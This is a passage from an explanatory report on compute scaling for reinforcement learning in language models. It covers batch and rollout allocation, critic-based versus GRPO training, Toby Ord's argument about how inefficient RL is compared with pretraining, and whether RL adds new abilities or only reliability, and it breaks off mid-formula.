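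In that earlier version, the larger model always did better at equal compute. With the two largest sizes added, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at small budgets, because the same compute allowed it more training steps. The gains in k also shrank beyond 32 billion. Only one model in the series is larger than that, so the evidence for levelling off is thin. However, a curve fitted to the six smaller sizes predicted the slope of the 72-billion model well. The formula also fitted four Llama 3 models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

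Three features of the study limit what a developer can conclude from it. The fitted line has no ceiling, so, like the log-linear law, it can only describe the stretch of training that Tan's team observed. The team also suspect that larger models learn faster mainly because they have had more pretraining. A developer choosing between two finished base models can ignore the cost of that pretraining, but one who has yet to pretrain the model can't. Finally, all of the RL training was on mathematics, and it barely helped with programming or science questions and made the larger models worse at logic puzzles.

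### Longer rollouts and larger batches

Khatri's team varied the length limit and the batch size on the 8-billion-parameter model and fitted the sigmoid to each run. C_mid is the compute, in GPU-hours, at which the fitted curve reaches half of its total gain.

| Run | C_mid | B (steepness) | A (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 768 rollouts per batch, up to about 14,000 tokens each | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
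| Length limit of about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Batch of 512 rollouts | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| Batch of 2,048 rollouts | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer rollouts and the larger batch each raised the ceiling by 0.035, more than the ±0.02 margin of error, and moved the halfway point more than four times further out. The difference between 512 and 768 rollouts is too small to be meaningful.

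The constants give a rough idea of how large a budget must be before the higher ceiling is worth having. If every run starts from a pass rate of 0.30, the standard run would reach 0.60 after 16,000 GPU-hours, and the run with longer rollouts only 0.53. The longer rollouts would catch up with the standard run at about 35,000 GPU-hours, and the larger batch at about 38,000. For longer rollouts, that point would move to about 40,000 GPU-hours with a starting pass rate of 0.20, or 28,000 with 0.40. On this measure, a developer with 10,000 GPU-hours should keep both settings at their standard values.

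On outside benchmarks, unlike on the held-out training problems, the run with 2,048 rollouts per batch did better than the standard one at every stage. A developer who cares about new kinds of problems may therefore want a larger batch well before the crossing point.

A larger batch helps because each update averages over more rollouts and is less noisy, but the same compute then allows fewer updates. A longer output limit lets the model finish attempts it would otherwise have to cut short. Both results come from one model trained on mathematics.

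### More problems, more rollouts or more steps

A batch can grow by including more problems or by attempting each problem more often. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, treat this as a problem of allocation. They count compute in rollouts:

C = B_p × n × M

B_p is the number of problems in each batch, n is the number of rollouts per problem and M is the number of update steps. With 32 problems per batch, a step uses 256 rollouts at n = 8 and 16,384 at n = 512, so the same rollout budget covers 64 times as many steps at n = 8.

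The team used about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours, mainly to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems. Before this training, the model succeeded in 30–60% of its attempts at the easy problems and at most about 6% of its attempts at the hard ones. For each budget, the researchers looked for the combination that scored best on held-out problems.

The best number of rollouts per problem (n) rose with the budget and then levelled off. Runs with a small n improved quickly and then stalled, while runs with a large n started slowly but kept improving. On the easy problems, the best n levelled off at 512, and going as high as 2,048 didn't help. On the hard problems, it levelled off at a lower value, and n = 512 gave a worse final score.

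The resulting rule is to fit how the best n grows with budget on smaller runs, set n from that curve, keep the number of problems per batch as small as stable training allows, and use the remaining budget for more steps. On the easy set, varying the number of problems moved the score over a range of only 1.9%, compared with 9.2% for n. On the hard set the ranges were 2.2% and 3.1%, so the rule is much less clear-cut there.

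If the hardware fixes the total batch size, the number of attempts per problem (n) can rise only if the number of problems per batch (B_p) falls. On the easy problems, short runs did best with many problems and few attempts at each, while long runs did best with few problems and many attempts at each. On the hard problems, the best split did not shift steadily with the length of the run.

Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that extra rollouts helped in different ways on the two sets. On easy problems, large groups mainly increased how often the model solved a problem in all of four attempts, so it became more reliable. On hard problems, large groups mainly increased how often it succeeded in at least one of the four, so it found solutions to more problems.

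With only one problem to learn, theory would favour more steps over more rollouts. The researchers attribute the difference to interference between problems, where an update that helps with one harms another. Even on the easy set, some problems had a success rate near zero by the end of training. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

The rule depends on stable training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, has to grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch eight times as large needs a rate about 2.8 times as high. Training on easy problems also needed two penalties, one to keep the model's answers varied and one to keep the model close to its starting point. On hard problems the same penalties made training unstable, so the team removed them.

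The researchers repeated part of the experiment on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. Larger groups again did better at high budgets, but the best size was no longer 512, and on easy problems the held-out score stalled or fell at n = 128. The early version of Tan's paper found the same upward trend with groups of 4 to 32 on a 7-billion-parameter model. All of this evidence is from mathematics and from models of at most 8 billion parameters.

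Khatri and colleagues seem to disagree, since they call rollouts per problem a second-order choice. They kept the total batch at 768 and tried groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32, which gave ceilings of 0.585, 0.610, 0.590 and 0.595, with no trend. But those groups were all small and covered a narrow range. In their main experiment, Cheng, Xie and colleagues fixed the number of problems per batch (B_p), so raising the number of rollouts per problem (n) also enlarged the batch, which may explain some of the benefit. It can't explain all of it, because on easy problems larger groups also did better in long runs with the total batch fixed. Khatri's team expected clearer differences with batches of 2,000 or more.

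New problems add little over repeating old ones, as long as the set is not tiny. Tan's team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a fixed total number of examples, drawn either once from a large set or many times from smaller ones. Repeating each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, but at 100 repetitions the model began to overfit, learning the particular problems instead of how to solve others like them. Cheng, Xie and colleagues also saw overfitting with a small set. With 6,000 problems, performance kept improving up to n = 512, but with 500 it peaked at n = 256 and the model overfit at 512.

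The mix of problems matters too. When the same team trained the model only on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, the model lost much of its ability on easier ones. Replacing half the set with easy problems largely prevented this and reduced performance on the hard ones only slightly. Adding very easy problems didn't help.

For problems that the model almost never solves, more rollouts soon become impractical. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, calculate how many of N rollouts belong to groups with mixed results and can therefore teach the model something:

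N × [1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N]

where p is the chance of success. At p = 0.001, a group of 16 yields an average of 0.25 useful rollouts. The researchers estimate that a stable update would take at least 10,000 rollouts, of which about ten would succeed. They instead fine-tuned the model on several worked solutions to each such problem and began RL only once it succeeded at least 5% of the time. Their tests used a model with just 0.5 billion parameters on a narrow branch of mathematics.

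### Generation, updates and feedback

The budget can also be divided by type of work. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) held total FLOP roughly constant and varied the shares used for generating rollouts, updating the weights and computing rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

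With simple automatic rewards, the best runs of the 3-billion-parameter model spent about 72% of their compute on updates, close to the three-quarters that the simple FLOP count gives. With a process reward model, a separate network that scores the steps of a solution, the best share was about 44%. The share was lower because running the reward model, which had 7 billion parameters to the trained model's 3 billion, took a large part of the budget.

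It is hard to tell whether the better feedback was worth paying for. Wilhelm and Kao tested the trained models on 500 problems from two public benchmarks. The best accuracy was 71.4% with the process reward model and 70.8% with a plain check of the final answer. With 500 problems, the standard error is about 2 points, so the 0.6-point difference could easily be chance.

The best split also depended on the measure of success. The runs with the most updates usually had the highest final-answer accuracy, but a middle setting scored best when a model judged the quality of the reasoning. The experiments used only two rollouts per problem, so with a plain check of the final answer, a pair provided a training signal only when exactly one of the two succeeded. A procedure for choosing the split from small pilot runs found the right region but did not beat the baseline in held-out tests, and the researchers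 do not claim to have found a general law.

### When a critic pays

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether it belongs to the key step or to a pointless detour. A critic can distinguish between them by predicting the final reward from each point in the rollout. If the prediction drops sharply after a certain action, training can penalize that action. But the critic must also be trained, and its predictions may be wrong.

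Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared GRPO with PPO in more than 1,200 training runs at the data company Scale AI, 96 of them with language models. The more heavily PPO is set to bootstrap, the more its estimate of an action's value depends on the critic's next few predictions rather than the actual outcome. This usually reduces noise but passes on more of the critic's errors.

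The researchers describe the quality of an update by how closely it points in the ideal direction, the one that would raise the expected reward fastest. On average, the cosine of the angle between the two is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

In this formula, B is the number of rollouts in the batch, not the steepness of the sigmoid. The noise scale ν measures random variation between rollouts, and c is the cosine that remains when the batch is large enough to average out that variation. Critic errors lower c, and a larger batch can't correct them.

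In a made-up example, PPO has c = 0.80 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 0.95 and ν = 1,000. PPO scores higher with 100 rollouts (0.57 versus 0.29), but GRPO scores higher with 10,000 (0.91 versus 0.80). Their scores are equal at about 2,100 rollouts.

A longer task raises the noise, because a single reward at the end covers more actions. In HalfCheetah, a simulation where the model learns to make a two-legged body run, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 with 5 actions to 4,032 with 200. In Pendulum, a simpler balancing task, the batch size at which GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO rose from 4 with 5 actions to 256 with 25 and 65,536 with 200. This fits Hilton's result that longer horizons mostly multiply the amount of experience needed.

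The language models followed the same pattern, with smaller gaps. On mathematics, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO beat GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batches of 4 and 16, while GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and 4,096. In the other test, a 4-billion-parameter model acted as an agent, typing commands into a computer terminal for up to 64 turns per task. PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

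Wei and colleagues also estimated how much compute the agent runs used. PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 in 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18–29% less compute. A critic is therefore worth the extra compute when the developer can run few rollouts per update, and GRPO needs more rollouts to catch up on longer tasks. Frontier developers can afford large batches, but their agent tasks may also run much longer than 64 turns, so the experiment does not show which method suits them.

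The agent result is valuable because nearly everything else known about dividing an RL budget is based on mathematics. But it comes from one training run for each setting, with one small model. The critics could also see the tests used for grading and the target state of each task, which the trained model could not. A critic without that information might save less.

### Costs that remain after training

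A larger batch, more rollouts per problem and a critic all use extra compute only during training, so the developer pays for them once. The critic is not part of the finished model. A larger model or a longer reasoning limit can also raise the cost of every answer the model later gives.

Scout uses about 2.1 times as many parameters per token as the 8-billion-parameter model, and the longer limit in Khatri's experiments allows about 2.3 times as many tokens. With both changes, an answer of the maximum length would take nearly five times the compute, not counting the extra attention computation that long texts require. These two changes and the larger batch gave the clearest gains in the ceiling.

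Spending more on RL can make answers longer even if the model's size and length limit stay the same. In Khatri's run with 2,048 rollouts per batch, the average rollout grew longer than in the standard run. Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that the best models at high budgets tended to write more. In the early version of Tan's study, the larger models' answers grew longer as RL continued and their accuracy rose. None of these studies shows how much of the improvement would remain if the developer then made the model give shorter answers.

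## How much less does RL return per unit of compute than pretraining, and why?

A rollout that ends in a pass or a fail gives the model at most one bit of information to learn from, whether it runs to a hundred tokens or a million. In pretraining, the model can learn something from every token. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), estimated the size of this gap in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In a second essay, he used OpenAI's charts to argue that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute would take a millionfold increase in RL compute. The information gap is large on any reasonable count, but the millionfold figure is much less certain because it depends on slopes read off a few charts and on an estimate, made before reasoning models, of how much inference compute can replace training compute.

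### One bit per rollout

An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a fair coin toss carries one bit and less likely events carry more. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000, without knowing which tokens are common, takes about 16 bits. Ord treats this as the most a model can learn per token at the start of pretraining. Once the model knows how common each token is, the maximum drops to about 11 bits. For most of training, the earlier text makes the next token fairly predictable, leaving only about 3 bits to learn per token.

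The pretraining laws give nearly the same number. Dividing a cross-entropy loss by 0.693 converts it to bits, so Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.974 is 2.85 bits per token. Ord's own check uses GPT-4, which he estimates has about 10¹² parameters, or 3 × 10¹³ bits of storage, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That is also 3 bits per token, but it measures only how much the model could store and doesn't show how much it learned.

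The RL step from the first section, with 768 rollouts of up to 14,336 tokens each, yields at most 768 bits from as many as 11 million tokens, or 0.00007 bits per token. Pretraining on 11 million tokens would yield 33 million bits, about 43,000 times as many. RL also takes about 8N FLOP per token compared with 6N for pretraining, so pretraining yields about 57,000 times as many bits per FLOP. If rollouts finished early, averaging 4,000 tokens, that ratio would fall to about 16,000.

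Pretraining this 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens would offer about 60 gigabytes of information. The same compute would be enough for about 11,000 RL steps, which would offer about one megabyte.

The gap grows with the length of the task. DeepSeek's R1 model generated about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition, and its May 2025 update generated about 23,000. Ord therefore estimates that the RL behind early reasoning models yielded less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. Agent tasks are even longer. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half.

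Ord guesses that such an attempt takes about a million tokens of output, based on a token allowance rather than a measured training run. With a pass/fail reward, RL on these tasks would then yield less than one bit per million tokens, or about three million times less than pretraining.

A rollout yields a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. If it succeeds with probability p, the average information per rollout is the entropy

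H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Each term is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the information it carries. At p = 0.01, a success carries 6.6 bits but happens only once in a hundred attempts. The other 99 attempts fail, and each failure carries about 0.014 bits because it was almost certain. The average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per million tokens, at 14,336 tokens per rollout |
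|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 70 |
| 25% or 75% | 0.81 | 57 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.29 | 20 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 | 5.6 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.01 | 0.8 |

Switching to shorter tasks doesn't help much if the model is already good at them. A 1,000-token task with a 99% success rate yields 81 bits per million tokens, fewer than the 100 bits from a 10,000-token task with a 50% success rate. Ord notes that this could be a problem for developers who want to push reliability above 99%, which many practical uses require.

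### What the count leaves out

As Ord acknowledges, all these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. The limit for pretraining is loose. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, even an ideal predictor would have a loss of 1.817 nats, or 2.62 bits, per token, because text is partly unpredictable. Better prediction could have removed only the other 0.23 bits of Chinchilla's loss. If we count only those, the gap in the worked example falls from 43,000 to about 3,200 per token.

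A pass or fail has no such random part, since an automatic check normally gives the same result for the same rollout. But the model still learns less than the full bit, because GRPO gives every token in the rollout equal credit or blame, whether or not it affected the result.

Some bits of information are also more useful than others. Knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful for the task in question, while much of what a model can learn from web text is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board (Ord's example).

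RL also trains the model on its own mistakes. Suppose a model tends to drop a minus sign and carry the error through the rest of its algebra. Its pretraining text contains few examples of someone catching that particular mistake partway through, but its rollouts contain many cases of the mistake and perhaps a few in which the model catches it. The RL update makes the model more likely to catch it. One bit of information from these rollouts may improve the pass rate more than thousands of bits about text in general, although the size of the difference is hard to estimate.

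Developers can also raise the limit on information by rewarding partial success. A score for the number of tests passed out of 20 has 21 possible values, so it carries up to 4.4 bits. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could carry 32 bits, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Even 32 bits would be very little for a task with a million tokens. A critic can assign credit more precisely, but it usually has to learn to do this from the same pass-or-fail results.

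Ord's best guess is that RL succeeds, despite how little information it provides, by sacrificing breadth for depth. DeepMind's game-playing systems became much better than any person at a single game, but RL on one Atari game usually made it harder for the system to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer chose to target, so an improvement on one test used to come with improvements in many untested areas. Ord expects this to become less true as RL makes up more of training.

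In open experiments, RL on mathematics did little for other subjects or even harmed tool use, which fits this view. But those experiments trained on a single subject, so they are not a fair test of RL on many, and Muse Spark's gains outside its RL training set are evidence against it.

### How half a slope becomes a factor of a million

Ord turned from theory to benchmark results in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025. He started with two charts that OpenAI had released with o1 a year earlier. Both plot accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic axis. One shows the RL compute used to train o1, and the other shows the inference compute it uses to answer.

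OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord judged that each covers a factor of almost exactly 100. That November he reproduced a labelled version, which confirms this, in a revised essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* By his reading, 100 times the inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, so the RL line is about half as steep.

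On a logarithmic axis, halving the slope has a large effect. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds s points, then multiplying RL compute by r adds s × log₁₀ r. Inference adds twice as much per tenfold increase, so multiplying inference compute by i adds 2s × log₁₀ i. The two gains are equal when log₁₀ r = 2 × log₁₀ i, or

r = i²

Matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute therefore takes 10,000 (100²) times the RL compute. Ten times the RL compute gives about the same gain as 3.2 times the inference compute.

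Ord checked the rule against other OpenAI charts. One, from the launch of o3, shows accuracy on a different version of AIME as o1 and then o3 were trained with RL. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases in compute, or 15.5 points for each. In another chart, which compares the finished models at different answer lengths, o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts if o3 had ten times the RL compute. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

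The comparison with GPT-5 is weak evidence. OpenAI has not said how much RL compute GPT-5 received, and Ord says only that the result would fit a further tenfold increase. Developers can also shorten answers by training a model to reason more concisely, so a model that needs a third of the tokens has not necessarily had ten times as much RL. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that Anthropic made reasoning more concise in this way between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.

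To bring in pretraining, Ord uses two earlier estimates of how inference trades off against training. They come from Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) and from *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), by Villalobos and Atkinson at Epoch AI. According to Ord, both found that matching 100 times the training compute takes roughly 1,000 times the inference compute. If p is the increase in pretraining compute, this gives i = p^1.5, and since r = i²,

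r = (p^1.5)² = p³

Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before it. RL compute would have to grow by a factor of a million (100³) to match the improvement from one such step.

No one could read a millionfold increase directly off a chart like OpenAI's, because at 15 points per tenfold increase it would add 90 points, almost the whole range of the test. The estimate also multiplies two exponents, so small errors in either have large effects. For example, a rise from 33% to 66% is 33 points, slightly more than half of the 60 points from inference. Without rounding that ratio to one half, the 10,000 becomes about 4,300 and the million about 290,000.

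### What the charts can't separate

In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepts that inference often looks like the more efficient use of compute for tasks a model can already solve by thinking longer. It says Ord may understate this advantage, because he mostly leaves out methods such as generating many answers and picking the best. But it considers the evidence on RL too thin to put much confidence in the 10,000 figure, because OpenAI's charts have few points and outsiders don't know the training details that scaling trends often depend on.

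The slope can also change with the training method. Epoch AI cites a study by Khatri and colleagues in which performance rose more than twice as steeply with their ScaleRL recipe as with GRPO, although they used far less compute than OpenAI. If better methods have doubled the slope of OpenAI's RL curve since o1 without changing the inference curve, RL would now be on a par with inference, and its exponent relative to pretraining would fall from 3 to 1.5. Epoch AI thinks considerable progress is likely, mainly from better and more varied tasks, because OpenAI had little reason to economise on RL when it was a small part of the total cost.

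Khatri's sigmoid is another reason for caution about comparing slopes. With the constants from the paper's standard run and a starting pass rate of 0.30, the curve at its steepest rises 34 points per tenfold increase in compute. This is twice the rate Ord reads from the o1 chart, though the whole run can gain at most 31 points. The slope depends on how hard the test is, how high the ceiling is and how far training has progressed. Ord presumes that OpenAI's straight lines are the middle part of an S-curve, so a ratio of two slopes measured there may not hold on another test or at a later stage of training.

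Comparing released models also doesn't isolate the effect of RL. Between o1 and o3, OpenAI may have changed the base model, the training problems, the RL method and the reasoning settings, as well as the amount of RL, and any gain could reflect all of these changes. Ord made the same point about Anthropic's first reasoning model, warning that comparisons between released models would exaggerate the effect of RL. The other changes could also hide a weakness in RL or make up for it.

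For that earlier analysis, Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 3.6, which he assumed was its starting point. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the newer model scored about 6 points higher at the same answer length. It also benefited from answers up to 30 times as long, which added another 28 points. Ord credits those 28 points to inference, but the older model couldn't have gained them just by writing longer answers. RL made the longer reasoning useful, so RL's share of the total gain depends on whether we count those points toward it.

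This also limits where r = i² can apply. If xAI's Grok 4 had 10,000 times as much RL as some early version of itself, the rule, taken literally, would imply that the early version could match it with 100 times the inference compute. One reader put this case to Ord and argued that RL raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping. Ord replied that RL does enable longer reasoning, and that most of its benefit comes this way. Epoch AI likewise notes that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount of inference, which means there is no exchange rate between RL and inference for those tasks.

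Longer answers are not always worse value for money. As *Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* argues, an agent may use more tokens because it is doing a bigger job, while its cost remains a steady fraction of what a person would cost. The AIME charts avoid this complication because the test stays the same.

### Why the slope might be lower

The information argument does not directly explain Ord's slopes. If RL needed 50,000 times as much compute as pretraining for every improvement, its curve on a logarithmic compute axis would be 4.7 orders of magnitude further right but just as steep. A reader pointed this out in reply to the second essay, and Ord agreed that the theory did not have quite the right shape to explain his result. Hilton found that longer horizons mostly multiply the compute needed, which would shift the curve in the same way. RL's slope can be lower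 only if RL loses efficiency faster during training than pretraining does.

Longer rollouts could cause this. During training, the average length of DeepSeek R1's answers grew roughly linearly, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length is proportional to the number of steps taken so far, S, then total compute grows as S², so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times the steps. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of S, each tenfold increase in compute raises it half as much as it would with rollouts of fixed length.

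More generally, if rollout length grows as S^k, compute grows as S^(k+1) and the slope falls by a factor of k + 1. This calculation assumes that progress depends on the number of steps and not on how much the model writes in each one, so it is at best a partial explanation. It also suggests that controlling rollout length would help.

Overfitting could also flatten the curve. If a developer keeps adding compute without adding problems, the model will eventually repeat the same problems so often that its scores on outside tests improve less. The same reader argued that early RL was especially prone to this because compute was cheap compared with making new problems. As RL compute becomes expensive, it makes sense to spend more on new problems too, and the slope should move closer to that of pretraining.

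The comparison with pretraining is less clear at high accuracy. A model that succeeds at 95% of its RL attempts learns little from each one, but a model in pretraining also learns less as its predictions improve. Harder material can restore some of the learning signal in both.

Taking these effects together, the reader guessed that RL would turn out to be worse than pretraining by a power of 1.5 to 2, compared with Ord's 3. This was a judgement and not a fit to data, but the choice of exponent matters a great deal:

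| Increase in pretraining compute | Matching RL increase, power of 1.5 | Power of 2 | Power of 3 (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.8 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 10 times | 32 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 100 times | 1,000 times | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

These increases are all relative to the current level of each kind of compute. If RL currently uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a hundredfold increase in RL adds only about as much compute as pretraining already uses. A tenfold increase in pretraining adds about nine times that amount. If RL has to grow by the square of the pretraining increase for the same improvement, these two increases would be equally useful, so RL would be a much better use of additional compute despite its lower slope.

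RL also has an advantage that the table leaves out, which is that it doesn't make the model larger. By Hoffmann's law, the best use of 100 times the pretraining compute is a model with about ten times the parameters, which needs about ten times as much compute to generate each token. RL may increase the compute per answer by making answers longer, but a comparison based only on training compute counts neither increase.

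Another reader argued that the exact exponent matters little as long as the two stages are similar in size and grow together, because pretraining then mostly determines the rate of improvement. RL's lower slope becomes a problem if pretraining stops growing, for example because developers run out of good text. Ten times the RL compute would then improve a model only as much as 2.2 times the pretraining compute with Ord's exponent, or 3.2 to 4.6 times with the alternatives.

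### Have the cheap gains run out?

Ord's forecast depends on how small RL was at the start as well as on its slope. As an illustration, he supposes that RL added 1% to the cost of pretraining for o1 and 10% for o3. Extending his example shows how quickly the next tenfold increase becomes expensive:

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Effect of a further tenfold increase in RL on the total |
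|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2 | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 9.2 times |

At the top of the table, 9% more training compute gives a developer the same benefit as roughly tripling inference compute, which is very worthwhile for a company with many users. Further down, the same benefit requires almost ten times as much training compute. Ord estimated that by late 2025 developers had already increased RL training about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply that total by about a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, it would mean replacing every GPU with five data centres the size of the original.

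A chart from the launch of Grok 4 suggested that xAI was already spending as much compute on RL as on pretraining, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. In October 2025 he expected that another tenfold increase in RL compute might bring one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, and that cheap gains would then end. In the November version, he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much RL. In February 2026 he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum that his predictions were "more about appreciable slowing in 2027+ rather than 2026". He also expected METR's measurements of task length to keep rising, partly because of higher spending on inference.

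It is not yet clear whether Ord was right. Frontier models have continued to improve through 2026, which counts against the essay if it is read as predicting an immediate stall. This progress is also hard to reconcile with the October version's suggestion, which Ord softened in November, that developers may already have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. But it is compatible with his claim about cheap RL, because better base models, better methods and longer reasoning could account for much of it.

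The RL curves published since then don't contradict Ord either. Meta's log-linear results for Muse Spark show RL continuing to work at a frontier developer, but they also fit Ord's rule, which assumes that each further gain takes a constant multiple of the compute already used. Without knowing the compute per step, outsiders can't work out how large Meta's RL run was relative to pretraining, so they can't tell whether the gains took little compute. The evidence that ScaleRL is more efficient comes from much smaller runs, and those levelled off too.

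The Unjournal commissions public reviews of research. Its *Team Discussion* (2026) noted in April that no one had yet done an independent quantitative audit of Ord's argument. A direct test would start several RL runs of different sizes from the same base model, with the same method and problems, and compare the results at fixed answer lengths. Repeating this with base models that had received different amounts of pretraining would measure the exponent directly, without using an exchange rate taken from inference. Frontier developers are best placed to run these tests, but they keep most of their training curves confidential.

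## How should a budget be divided between pretraining and RL?

The best split depends partly on whether RL can teach a model new abilities. If RL only makes a model more reliable at problems the model could already solve now and then, pretraining limits what the model can do, and a developer who wants new abilities must pay for more pretraining. If RL can also teach new abilities, it should get a larger share of the budget. Researchers disagree about which is true. Shen and colleagues looked for evidence on this question in small models trained on chess, and used the same models to measure the best split directly.

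### New abilities or more reliable old ones

The usual test compares pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, before and after RL. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which can be close to 1 at large k even when p is small. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k at large k measures how many problems it can solve at all, known as its coverage.

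Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this test on open models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but their starting models caught up when given tens or hundreds of attempts, and overtook them with more. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

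Both changes can happen at once because they depend on different problems. Take a made-up test with an easier half and a harder half:

| | Success rate, easier half | Success rate, harder half | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 61% |

RL nearly doubles the model's accuracy here, but puts many of the harder problems out of reach.

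With hundreds of attempts, a model might also reach the right answer by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the grade-school problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing, showed the same overall pattern.

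The choice of RL algorithm made little difference. With each of six algorithms, the trained model's pass@1 stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, did widen coverage. But Yue's team studied existing methods on tasks that take a single response, and left open whether a model trained with much more RL could eventually overtake the base model.

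Two other studies from 2025 suggest the opposite. In ProRL, Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged RL broadened coverage. Yuan and colleagues concluded that RL can combine skills from pretraining into new ones.

Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes in the experiments they used to compare the sigmoid with the straight line. RL most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training set reversed the change in coverage on CodeContests, a programming test. Qwen and Google's Gemma both improved at mathematics after training on the same problems, but their scores moved in opposite directions on many tests in other subjects.

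Cheng's team compared the strategies that Qwen used before and after RL on 240 questions, with 16 responses per question from each version of the model. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the responses after RL used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the base model's responses compared every pair of matches directly, while 11 of the 16 responses after RL used a binary search.

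The base model may already use such a strategy, even if it doesn't appear in the sampled responses. If the model uses it 5% of the time, a sample of 16 responses has a 44% chance of containing no examples.

Cheng and colleagues' theory of the scaling curves also shows how coverage can change without the model gaining new strategies. RL favours the strategies that work on the most relevant training problems and keeps their relative probabilities from the base model. If another task needs a strategy outside that group, the model gets worse at it. Pass@N is most sensitive to problems with a success rate of about 1/N. For example, raising the success rate on a problem from 0.01% to 0.5% increases pass@1024 from 10% to 99% but pass@1 by only half a percentage point.

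A change in pass@k therefore can't establish whether RL teaches new abilities, but it does show where RL is likely to help. Coverage tends to grow on tasks where the base model is weak but sometimes succeeds. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RL struggles to get past the base model's limits because it has no correct attempts to reinforce.

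Reliability is also worth paying for in its own right. A correct solution among 255 wrong ones is of little use to someone who can't tell which one is correct. Where a program can check the answers, the developer could generate many attempts instead of doing more RL, but would then pay for the extra attempts on every request.

### The split implied by two slopes

A simple calculation shows how a developer who cares about pass@1 might divide a budget. Suppose the score rises by s points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute and by g points for every tenfold increase in RL compute. Apart from a constant, the score is

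s × log₁₀ C_pre + g × log₁₀ C_RL

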